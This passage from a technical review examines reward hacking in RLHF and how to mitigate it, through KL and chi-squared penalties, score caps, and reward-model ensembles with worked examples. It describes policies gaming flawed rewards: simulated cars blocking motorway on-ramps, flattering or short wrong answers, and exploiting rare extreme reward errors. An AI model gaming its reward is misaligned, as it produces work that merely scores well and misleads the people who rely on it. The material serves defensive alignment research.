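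A third approach charges for distance only as much as the reward's errors require. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation ρ between learned reward and true quality over the reference policy's outputs. They measure distance by the χ² divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the new probability divided by the old one, minus 1. For any policy, the gain in true quality, in standard deviations, is at least

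(1/ρ) × [gain in learned reward, in standard deviations − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

A developer who wants this guarantee to be as strong as possible should subtract from the learned reward a penalty of

(standard deviation of R) × √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

The penalty shrinks as the reward model becomes more accurate, and it is zero for a perfect reward model. Unlike β in the usual objective, the coefficient comes from a property of the reward model that a developer can estimate.

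The guarantee is conservative because it has to cover every pattern of errors that fits the same correlation. In the normal example, the coefficient is 0.71, the standard deviation of the error. Among policies of the form π*, the guarantee is strongest near t = 0.71, where the guaranteed gain is 0.31 and the actual gain is 0.71. At t = 1.33, the optimum given by the regression slope, the guarantee no longer rules out a loss. With β = 0.5, a developer who trusts the normal model would set w to 0.67, while one who trusts only the correlation would set it to about 0.35.

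### Where the straight line bends

If learned reward and quality are jointly normal, an extra point of learned reward predicts the same two thirds of a point of quality among ordinary outputs and extraordinary ones. Real reward models lack this constant slope. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles. Higher speed correlates with shorter journeys when people drive normally, but that correlation could not have predicted what the cars learned when trained without a penalty. They blocked the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the traffic already on the motorway fast while everyone else waited.

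*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) presents an example small enough to calculate exactly. A reference policy has five possible outputs, and two flawed reward models score them.

| Output | Reference probability | True quality | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
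| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Reward A is nearly right about the common outputs and badly wrong about two rare ones. The reference policy's average quality is 0.31. As t increases, quality under reward A rises to about 0.67 near t = 6, then falls to 0.40 at t = 20. Best-of-n quality peaks at 0.68 with eight draws and falls to 0.29 with 100, slightly below the reference policy.

Over the reference policy's outputs, reward A has a correlation of 0.93 with true quality and a regression slope of 0.96, so the normal formula gives almost no discount at any β. The exact optimal w is also a regression slope, but over the trained policy's outputs instead of the reference policy's. This is because a slight increase in t changes quality at the rate Cov(U, R) and the KL divergence at the rate t × Var(R), both measured on the current policy. Their effects on net value balance when β × t, which is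 w, equals the current slope, Cov(U, R) / Var(R).

For reward A, that slope shrinks as training pushes probability towards outputs 4 and 5.

| β | Best w | t | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.71 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 4.50 | 0.65 |

With a strong penalty, the policy stays close to the reference, so the original slope is a good guide. With β = 0.1, the best weight is less than half of what the normal formula recommends. Full weight would give a net gain of 0.14, compared with 0.26 at the best weight. It would also give lower quality (0.62 against 0.65), so a discount would be justified even without a penalty for distance. Without that penalty, the developer should stop at the peak near t = 6, where the slope reaches zero.

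A developer can use this rule during training by sampling the current policy's outputs, getting trusted scores for them, and regressing those scores on the learned reward. Increasing the weight improves the policy as long as the slope exceeds w, but a slope below w means the policy has been optimized too far against the learned reward. The trusted scores must be in the same units as the distance cost and, as with tuning n, must not share the reward model's bias.

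No positive weight on reward B improves true quality, even though the reward is exactly right about three outputs and almost right about a fourth. It gives 0.90 to output 1, which is worthless and makes up half of what the reference policy produces. The slope is −0.75, and true quality falls from the start, to 0.28 at t = 1 and 0.26 at t = 2. How many outputs a reward model scores correctly matters less than how often the policy produces the wrongly scored ones and how high their scores are.

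Staying close to the reference policy gives little protection against this kind of error. Wahi also tests a restricted way of changing the distribution that can only shift probability along one fixed pattern, meant to stand in for prompt edits. The restriction prevents a collapse under reward A, where quality ends at 0.60, but not under reward B, where quality drops to 0.04.

Wahi shows that if the reward model's errors span a range of M, the average gap between score and quality can grow by at most M × √(K/2) over a distance of K nats. For reward A at its peak, M is 1.0 and K is 1.15, so the limit is 0.76. The gap actually grew by 0.13. The limit holds for every pattern of errors, so it gives little information about any particular one.

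In trained language models, having some restraint matters much more than choosing it well. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold reward. The table shows the median over five runs at the best penalty coefficient they tried.

| Training | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 16.37 |
| Learned reward, no penalty | 9.16 |
| Learned reward, KL penalty | 16.81 |
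| Learned reward, χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Either penalty turned a loss of 7.2 points into a gain of about half a point. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread among the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that χ² is better. The experiment also doesn't test the formula for the coefficient, because the researchers tried a range of values and reported the best.

### A policy is not an employee

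The algebra of piece rates carries over to training, but several of the reasons behind it don't. An employee's effort is a real sacrifice that the employer can't set, and doubling her pay doesn't double how tiring she finds the work. The KL penalty is a term the developer wrote, with a coefficient β the developer chose, so the developer can double both w and β without changing the optimal policy. An employer also has to offer enough salary to keep the employee from quitting, and training has no equivalent requirement.

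The developer also chooses the reference policy, and this choice can matter more than w. If supervised fine-tuning removed output 1 from the repertoire in Wahi's example and left the other four in the same proportions, the slope for reward B would change from −0.75 to 1.13. The reward model would be unchanged, but its one serious error would no longer affect anything the policy produces. The nearest equivalent in the contract literature is hiring a different manager under the same pay scheme.

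Noise appears in the denominator of both formulas, but for different reasons. In a contract, it lowers the best rate only if the agent dislikes risk. A policy trained to maximise average reward is risk-neutral, but the variance of the reward model's error still lowers w* because the policy can shift towards outputs that the model scores too highly. Noise that is redrawn each time an output is scored averages out and leaves the optimal policy unchanged, just as noise in pay does not affect the choices of a risk-neutral employee.

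The analogy to teachers' pay holds up well in one respect. A fixed wage can work for teachers because they do some good teaching without a bonus for it. Similarly, a reference policy has qualities that no reward model measures, and a low weight on the learned reward preserves most of them.

What happens to an unmeasured quality under stronger training depends on whether it competes with the measured one. Suppose that true quality is the sum of two features, that the reward model captures the first perfectly, and that it omits the second. In the normal model the best weight is

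1 + correlation × (standard deviation of omitted feature / standard deviation of measured feature)

If the features are unrelated, the best weight is 1, and omitting one from the reward does no harm. If they vary equally and have a correlation of −0.5, the best weight is 0.5. If the correlation is the same but the omitted feature varies twice as much as the included one, the best weight is zero. This matches the teacher model, where the best bonus depends on how much measured work displaces unmeasured work. The correlation among ordinary outputs can also be misleading. A short answer has room for both more evidence and clearer explanation, but once answers reach a length limit, more of one means less of the other.

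Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have compared reward design to incomplete contracting, the economics of agreements that can't provide for every contingency. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the multitask model into a formal claim about AI training. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent attaches these weights to the qualities:

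- g × (weight in the evaluation) + (1 − g) × (true value), for a quality that the evaluation covers
- (1 − g) × (true value), for one that it doesn't

Here g is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation doesn't cover. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of optimising under limited evaluation, and that patching individual faults can't end it.

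Much of the result comes from the term (1 − g) × (true value), which assumes that the agent already pursues the developer's real goal except to the extent that the evaluation distracts it. Suppose that two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers only one of them, at its true weight, and each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. With a budget of 1, an agent with g = 0 splits its effort evenly and produces a total quality of 1.41. At g = 0.5, the covered quality takes 80% of the effort and the total falls to 1.34. At g = 0.9, the total is 1.09. Evaluation only does harm in this model, so the best weight on it is always zero, and the model can't help a developer choose how much reward training to do.

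The paper's method for predicting which qualities will suffer also needs a correction. According to Wang and Huang, a covered quality gets too little effort whenever its weight in the evaluation is below its true value. But in the example with g = 0.5, if that weight falls from 1 to 0.8, the covered quality still takes 76% of the effort, far more than the ideal half, because the uncovered quality has lost even more weight. Developers therefore have to compare each quality with the others, not with a fixed standard. The underlying suggestion is still useful. Employers rarely know how strongly a pay scheme responds to each quality, but developers can measure this for a reward model before training begins, because it is a network they can differentiate.

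The model also predicts that, as an agent gains tools, the share of qualities covered by evaluation shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. If every pair of tools can interact in ways that matter, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools create 210. This prediction depends on each interaction needing its own check. A single score for the whole task would rank every outcome correctly if it equalled the weighted sum of all the qualities, so an evaluator is not limited by its number of outputs. Wang and Huang argue otherwise, on the grounds that one number carries too little information about many qualities.

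In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) leave out wages and effort and model an agent that knows its environment and picks whichever plan maximises a flawed reward for outcomes. They give conditions under which such an agent, if sufficiently capable, causes a catastrophe, defined as doing much worse than an agent that knows nothing. One example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software. If it acted at random, it would do little damage because it would struggle to get a single change accepted, but it could do a great deal if it were highly skilled and rewarded for few outages and passed tests. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) among earlier studies that point to catastrophic scenarios, and consider it unclear whether those scenarios would be easy to avoid.

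Marklund and colleagues also claim that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. The right limit resembles the best intermediate t in the five-output example, but adjusting w can't impose it. The agent in their model faces no KL penalty, so scaling its reward down does not change which plan it chooses.

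## Extreme errors, and why a cap can work where a lower weight fails

Lowering the weight can fail even with a KL penalty if a reward model makes a few enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then get arbitrarily high learned reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy and producing outputs that are no better. Whether this can happen depends on how quickly errors become rare as they get larger.

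### Heavy and light tails

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of its exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is light-tailed. The difference matters even without a KL penalty, when a developer keeps only the outputs that score above some threshold.

Suppose half of all outputs are good (quality 1) and half are bad (quality 0), and the score is quality plus an independent error. The table gives the share of kept outputs that are good under three error distributions: a power law, where the chance of an error above x is x^(−3) for x of at least 1; an exponential, where that chance is e^(−x); and a standard normal.

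| Outputs kept | Power-law error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Score above 2 | 89% | 73% | 87% |
| Score above 3 | 77% | 73% | 94% |
| Score above 11 | 57% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Score above 101 | 51% | 73% | over 99.9% |

A good output needs an error above 100 to score above 101, and a bad one needs an error above 101. Those errors are almost equally likely under the power law, so a huge score is almost no evidence of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality eventually returns to its original level as selection gets stricter.

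Scaling the scores down changes nothing in the table, but capping them at 2 helps. Every output scoring 2 or more then ties for first, and a developer who picks among them at random gets a good one 89% of the time, no matter how many outputs the policy draws.

### Unlimited reward at almost no distance

The theorem about KL divergence requires the learned reward to be heavy-tailed over the reference policy's outputs, to have a finite average, and to depend only on the finished text, as it normally does in RLHF. It doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. To conclude that true quality doesn't improve, Kwa and colleagues also assume that quality is light-tailed, because a light-tailed quantity can't change much when the KL divergence is tiny.

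The power law shows how it works. The reference policy produces errors above one million with a probability of 10^(−18). Suppose training raises this to 0.001 and scales down everything else to make room. The average learned reward rises by about 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. The KL divergence is

0.001 × log(0.001 / 10^(−18)) + 0.999 × log 0.999

which is about 0.03 nats. The policy behaves exactly as before 999 times in a thousand, so average quality hardly changes. Going further out is cheaper still: moving a probability of one in a million to errors above one billion gains the same 1,000 for about 0.00005 nats.

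This can't happen with light-tailed rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite a proof that when a reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence. For a normal reward with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.03 nats limits the gain to about 0.26.

Lowering w doesn't stop the policy from gaining by seeking out extreme errors. If the policy moves a probability of 0.001 to outputs with errors above x, the weighted reward rises by at least 0.001 × w × x, while the penalty rises only with the logarithm of x. At w = 0.000001 and β = 1, errors of a million add 0.001 to the weighted reward and 0.03 to the penalty, so the policy no longer gains from them. Errors of a billion add 1 to the reward and only 0.05 to the penalty, so it still gains from those. For any weight above zero, some errors are large enough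 to add more to the reward than to the penalty. In the exact solution, the normalising constant Z is infinite for every positive w/β, so the best policy π* doesn't exist.

Exponential error is the borderline case. If the tail is e^(−x), Z is finite when w/β is below 1, so a lower weight can solve the problem completely.

With a cap of 10, moving a probability of 0.001 to the extreme outputs adds at most 0.01 to the average reward and still adds 0.03 nats of KL divergence. A cap also makes the weight useful again, because the weight then limits how much π* can raise any output's probability. If the cap lies B above the average capped score, π* can't multiply that probability by more than exp(wB/β). For B = 10 and w/β = 1, the limit is about 22,000, so the outputs with million-point errors stay below a probability of 10^(−13).

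The developer has to cap each output's score rather than the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that maps the average reward into a bounded range and then subtracts the KL divergence. A few extreme outputs can raise the average to the top of that range, and the KL penalty then pulls the rest of the policy back to the reference policy. Near-optimal policies therefore gain almost no true quality.

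### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. No training run will sample an output with a probability of 10^(−18), so the policy would have to reach it through a series of less extreme outputs. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that learned reward and KL divergence would both grow, possibly with some gain in quality. They are more pessimistic about controllers that hold the KL divergence at a target. Once the learned reward is large, a policy with a fixed KL divergence gains more by making its rare hacks more severe than by using some of that divergence to improve quality.

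Best-of-n can't produce the unlimited gain because it multiplies an output's probability by at most n. Its improvement in quality can still disappear, as it does with strict selection in the table.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, strong optimisation is safe. Kwa and colleagues show that average quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that quality is light-tailed too and has no ceiling. The reason is that exp(wR/β) splits into one factor for quality and another for error. Independence means that the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality, so quality rises as much as it would if the developer trained on quality itself at the same w/β. The error only adds distance. (Tails close to exponential need more care, since Z becomes infinite once w/β is large enough.)

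Strict selection can fail even with light-tailed errors if the errors are not independent of quality. Suppose quality is standard normal, and the reward model has normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 on outputs whose quality is within 1 of the average, but no error on the rest. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But among outputs with very high rewards, ordinary ones with lucky errors far outnumber excellent ones, and average quality approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. (Kwa and colleagues print the limit as 0, but outputs near the top of the noisy band need the least luck, so they come to make up nearly all of those selected.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence, rather than heavy tails, explains why true quality fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward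 models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they could test.

### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small one based on Pythia 1.4B. The scores of a model with a limited input length can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because there are only finitely many possible inputs. The researchers therefore asked whether a heavy-tailed distribution would describe the scores well over the range that occurs.

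On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked normally distributed, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. On 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a policy would produce, Starling's scores also looked roughly normally distributed.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama would produce it with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference policy and gain 0.019 in average reward. (The paper reports 0.026, which doesn't follow from its figures.) With β = 0.05, the penalty for that distance is 0.67, so the sequence would have to score 67 points above average to offset it, but it scored only 1.9 above. At the same distance,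 a developer could instead keep only the best of every 630,000 or so ordinary outputs.

These results suggest, but don't prove, that the error is light-tailed, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and both models are now old. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, by feeding the reward model raw token numbers without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. When a second reward model scored the same outputs as text, its scores rose and then fell.

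Tails measured before training may therefore not describe the scores reached during training. But the attack bypassed the normal input format, and the theorem requires a score that is large relative to how improbable the output was, not just a high score.

### Clipping and squashing the score

The simplest cap replaces the learned reward r with min(r, c). Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tried several values of c while training Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO. Lower values reduced the learned reward and raised the policy's win rate against its starting point. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, as expected if the reward model's errors were light-tailed.

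They also proposed a smooth cap called Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt it compares the output with M outputs from the reference policy:

PAR = average over the M reference outputs of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new output beats that reference output, so PAR always lies between 0 and 1. It is steepest where the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts.

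Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had earlier proposed the logarithm of the same probability:

u = log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))))

They derived it from a definition of the goal. An output is good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference output, and they suppose that the developer wants to sample from the reference policy's good outputs. Bayes' rule then multiplies each output's probability under that policy by its chance of being good. The exact solution π* does the same at w/β = 1 if the reward is the logarithm of that chance. u rises by about one point for each point of r when r is well below r_ref, and levels off just below zero when r is well above it.

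Fu and colleagues compared these methods after training for one pass through about 33,000 examples. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the outputs with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and to grade them on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
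| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to running mean ± 1 standard deviation | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The clipped run failed completely, probably because its cap depended on the running average. As the policy learned to exploit the reward model, the average rose, which raised the cap. A cap has to be based on something the policy can't change, such as a constant or the reference policy's scores.

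Rescaling scores by their running minimum and maximum performed nearly as well as PAR, although at any moment it only shifts the scores and multiplies them by a constant. That constant shrinks as the range of scores widens, so the method works much like a weight that falls during training. This result is evidence against the claim that caps are always needed, because a well-chosen lower weight can do nearly as well with the tails that ordinary reward models seem to have.

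PAR's benefit may also have little to do with errors in the reward. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large scores make that prediction unstable. PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. On another dataset, ordinary PPO collapsed with Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B while PAR stayed stable, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved under both. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

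The log-sigmoid did better in its original tests. Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, using many values of β. At every distance from the reference policy, policies trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons than those trained on the raw one, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. They also relied less on two habits that the reward models scored highly, answering in lists and advising users to consult a professional.

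The choice of r_ref matters a great deal. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set it separately for each prompt, at the estimated 85th percentile of the scores of 64 sampled outputs. When they fixed it at zero for all prompts, the transformation did worse than the raw score. The reward flattens out before the policy has learned much if r_ref is too low, and the transformation leaves the score almost unchanged if it is too high.

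PAR also flattens out at the bottom, which weakens the incentive to improve very bad outputs. With a single reference output, raising an output's reward from 6 points below the reference to 4 below adds 0.016 to PAR but 1.98 to the log-sigmoid. In best-of-n with a single reward, neither transformation changes which output is selected, because both preserve the ranking.

A bounded reward can still be wrong. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) added a brevity reward of 0 or 1 to a reward for correct mathematics, and models learned to give short wrong answers. Reducing the weight on brevity delayed this collapse but did not prevent it. No cap could have helped, because the brevity reward was already bounded and the errors were common.

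### Charging more for large changes in probability

Another remedy changes the penalty instead of the score. Laidlaw and colleagues base their chi-squared penalty, from the previous section, on a definition of reward hacking. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with true quality across a base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with lower true quality than the base policy.

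The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the negative of true quality. It also excludes reward B in the five-output example. The second condition excludes a policy that improves, but less than it could have. Skalse and colleagues had earlier defined a reward as unhackable only if it matched the true reward up to scale, which hardly any real reward does. The newer definition allows unlimited errors on outputs that the base policy almost never produces, so it covers heavy tails. But the worked case above would count as hacking under this definition only if true quality fell.

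In the worked case, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.001² / 10^(−18), or 10^12, where the KL divergence was 0.03. More generally, the gain in learned reward can't exceed

(standard deviation of R) × √χ²

so a limit on χ² also limits the gain, as long as the standard deviation is finite. If the chance of an error above x fell only as x^(−1.5), the variance would be infinite and the guarantee would disappear. A cap works for any tail.

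The best policy under a chi-squared constraint also has a different shape. Zhang and colleagues give it as

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(r(y) − threshold, 0) / Z

so probability grows in proportion to the score above a threshold instead of exponentially. They identify this with the chi-squared preference optimisation of Huang and colleagues (2025), a mainly theoretical proposal for a method similar to DPO.

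The example in the first section has a terse answer A, a fuller answer B and a flattering answer C. With the threshold at 0, the chi-squared policy produces B 71% of the time, C 29% and A never, for an average learned reward of 1.29. With a KL penalty that reaches the same learned reward, the policy produces B 37% of the time, C 46% and A 17%. The chi-squared policy gives the flattering answer less often, but it never gives the terse one, even to users who would like it.

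The chi-squared penalty also discourages useful discoveries, because it penalizes a rare insight as heavily as an equally rare exploit. Raising the probability of a rare and excellent output from one in a million to one in ten adds about 1.1 nats of KL divergence, slightly more than raising a common output from 5% to 50%. The first change adds about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence, and the second adds about 4.

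In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by too little to settle which is better. But across their environments, which also included traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to the choice of coefficient. Zhang and colleagues tested heavy-tailed rewards, where the theory predicts a large difference. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and made the tails heavy by raising each standardised score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, so that at the 8th power a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

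The gold reward then rose and collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. The second-order Rényi penalty is the logarithm of 1 + χ². However, all the runs used the same coefficient, and for any given policy the Rényi penalties are at least as large as the KL penalty. Some of the stability may therefore come from the penalty's greater strength rather than its shape.

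### Good outputs and excellent ones

A cap also discards real differences between the best outputs. Wang and colleagues compare an output that beats the reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. At w/β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second against the first by 10, while training on the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01. They argue that people would see little difference between the two outputs if the reference is already good, and that a learned reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably.

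Whether that argument holds depends on how the errors are distributed. In the previous section's example, where the reward model adds independent normal error, the best of 1,000 outputs is 2.65 above average in true quality. A hard cap at the 85th percentile amounts to choosing at random from the top 15%, which reduces the gain to 1.27. The cap loses about half the benefit and provides no protection in return, because high scores in that example are as informative as ordinary ones. With power-law errors, the cap helped because the scores above it were mostly luck.

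The loss from clipping can be even larger when true quality is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Real profits and losses include rare, enormous values, but an agent trained on clipped returns has no incentive to seek profits or avoid losses beyond the cap. The same could apply to research ideas if one in a thousand is worth more than all the others together.

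A developer therefore needs to know where the score stops tracking quality. To help find that point, they can get trusted judgements of outputs that score just above a proposed cap. If the higher-scoring outputs among these are still better, the cap is too low. If they are no better, or worse, the score differences above the cap are not worth keeping.

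## Discounting the reward only where the reward model is unsure

A cap or a lower weight treats two outputs with the same score identically, even if one resembles thousands of the rated examples the reward model was trained on and the other resembles none. A more precise method would discount the score only where the reward model is unreliable, but the developer would have to identify those cases without knowing the outputs' true quality.

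Disagreement between reward models can indicate where they are unsure. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size on the same ratings, varying only the random seeds. On held-out pairs like those in the training data, the models were about equally accurate. The largest models trained to judge summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models whose pretraining had used different seeds each picked the best of 16 new outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of this disagreement is expected, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, especially under a weak KL penalty, as the policy moved away from the outputs that people had rated.

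### Turning disagreement into a discount

The usual method is to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same outputs:

1. Train several reward models, typically five, on the same comparisons with different random seeds.
2. Put their scores on a common scale.
3. Score each new output with all of them.
4. Combine the scores into one reward that falls when they disagree.

The second step matters because ratings determine only the gaps between rewards, so each model's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by a different constant. If one model's scores were all 5 points too low, it would supply the minimum nearly every time and the other four would have little influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty during fitting, which pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

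For the last step, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious rules. One takes the lowest of the scores. The other takes

mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets how much disagreement costs. Suppose five reward models give a conventional answer scores of 1.6, 1.7, 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8, and give an unusual answer 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1.

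| Reward used | Conventional answer | Unusual answer |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 1.60 | 3.00 |
| Mean | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 1.64 | 1.11 |
| Minimum | 1.60 | 1.00 |

The unusual answer has the higher mean reward, but the variance discount ranks it below the conventional answer once λ exceeds 0.38. At w/β = 1, training on the first reward model alone would multiply the odds of the unusual answer against the conventional one by about 4. Training with the discount at λ = 0.5 multiplies them by 0.91.

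The variance rule depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the developer has to halve λ to keep the same ranking. The minimum has no coefficient to set, but its penalty grows with the size of the ensemble. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

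### What ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with open models. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality and had it label outputs for 46,000 prompts. The main ensembles had five members of 44 million parameters each, and the policy had 1.4 billion. To imitate disagreement among raters, they also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped.

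In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, though the paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70%. The gold reward never fell under either cautious rule. Plain averaging also produced large gains, but with noisy labels it eventually led to overoptimisation. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from combining several models, while caution mattered mainly when the labels were noisy.

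Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large (β = 0.2), and the policy then lost much of the possible improvement. Discounting the outputs on which the reward models disagreed let the researchers use a weaker KL penalty on the rest.

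An ensemble like this can still miss chance errors in the data, because all its members learn from the same comparisons, including the same flipped labels. All five may learn to give the same undeserved bonus to the harmless opening phrase that won seven of ten comparisons by chance. Training each model on a different sample of the comparisons would expose more of these errors, but Coste and colleagues gave every model all the data because models trained on less performed worse.

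Eisenstein and colleagues used human ratings and looked at where the diversity in an ensemble comes from. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, so they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not. They chose summaries with best-of-n and used a larger reward model to compare them with the reference policy's summaries.

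| Reward for choosing summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Here the cautious rules had little advantage. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score still fell in many runs, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

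Few developers could afford to pretrain a large language model five times. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper designs, such as several output layers on one shared network, or one network with several small sets of added parameters (LoRA adapters). One comparison it cites found the adapters more effective against reward hacking. But the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between ensemble members is less informative the more the members share.

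In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the reward models' parameters instead of their scores, so only one model has to be run. They fine-tune several copies of a pretrained model with different settings and data orders, then merge them. This works only because the copies start from the same pretraining. The merged model is at least as accurate as the individual models are on average. They think this is because each run memorises wrong labels in its own way, while the patterns that generalise are similar across runs and so remain after merging. Averaging scores, they argue, preserves the memorised errors.

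A policy trained on the merged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to an automatic judge used in place of human preferences. Merging more models delayed the fall in quality. But a merged model gives only one score, so it provides no measure of disagreement to show where the reward should be discounted.

### Making thinly rated outputs earn their score

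A more formal argument for discounts comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only on a fixed dataset. The developer subtracts a margin of error from each estimated reward and trains the policy to maximise the result, called a lower confidence bound.

Suppose raters preferred one answer to a baseline in 70 of 100 comparisons, and preferred another answer to the same baseline in 8 of 10. The estimated rewards relative to the baseline are log(70/30), or 0.85, and log(8/2), or 1.39. Their standard errors are 0.22 and 0.79, so subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.41 and −0.19. The second answer loses its lead because its estimate rests on so few comparisons. If it kept winning at the same rate, it would regain the lead after about 30 comparisons in total.

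A short calculation shows what this rule guarantees. Let R be the learned reward, U true quality and m the margin, and assume that R is within m of U for every output. Let P be the policy that maximises the average of R − m, and let Q be any other policy. Then

average U under P ≥ average (R − m) under P ≥ average (R − m) under Q ≥ average U under Q − 2 × (average m under Q)

The first step holds because R − m never exceeds U, the second because P maximises R − m, and the third because R is at least U − m. So P can be worse than Q by at most twice the average margin on Q's outputs.

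If P maximised R itself, the limit on the shortfall would be the average margin under Q plus the average margin under P. The second margin can be very large, because training can push P towards outputs unlike any that people have rated. Plain maximisation therefore needs ratings that cover everything the policy might produce, while the cautious rule only needs ratings that cover the outputs of one good policy.

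If the ratings don't cover any good policy, the guarantee is of little use. Even if the second answer in the example is better, the rule won't choose it until more people have rated it.

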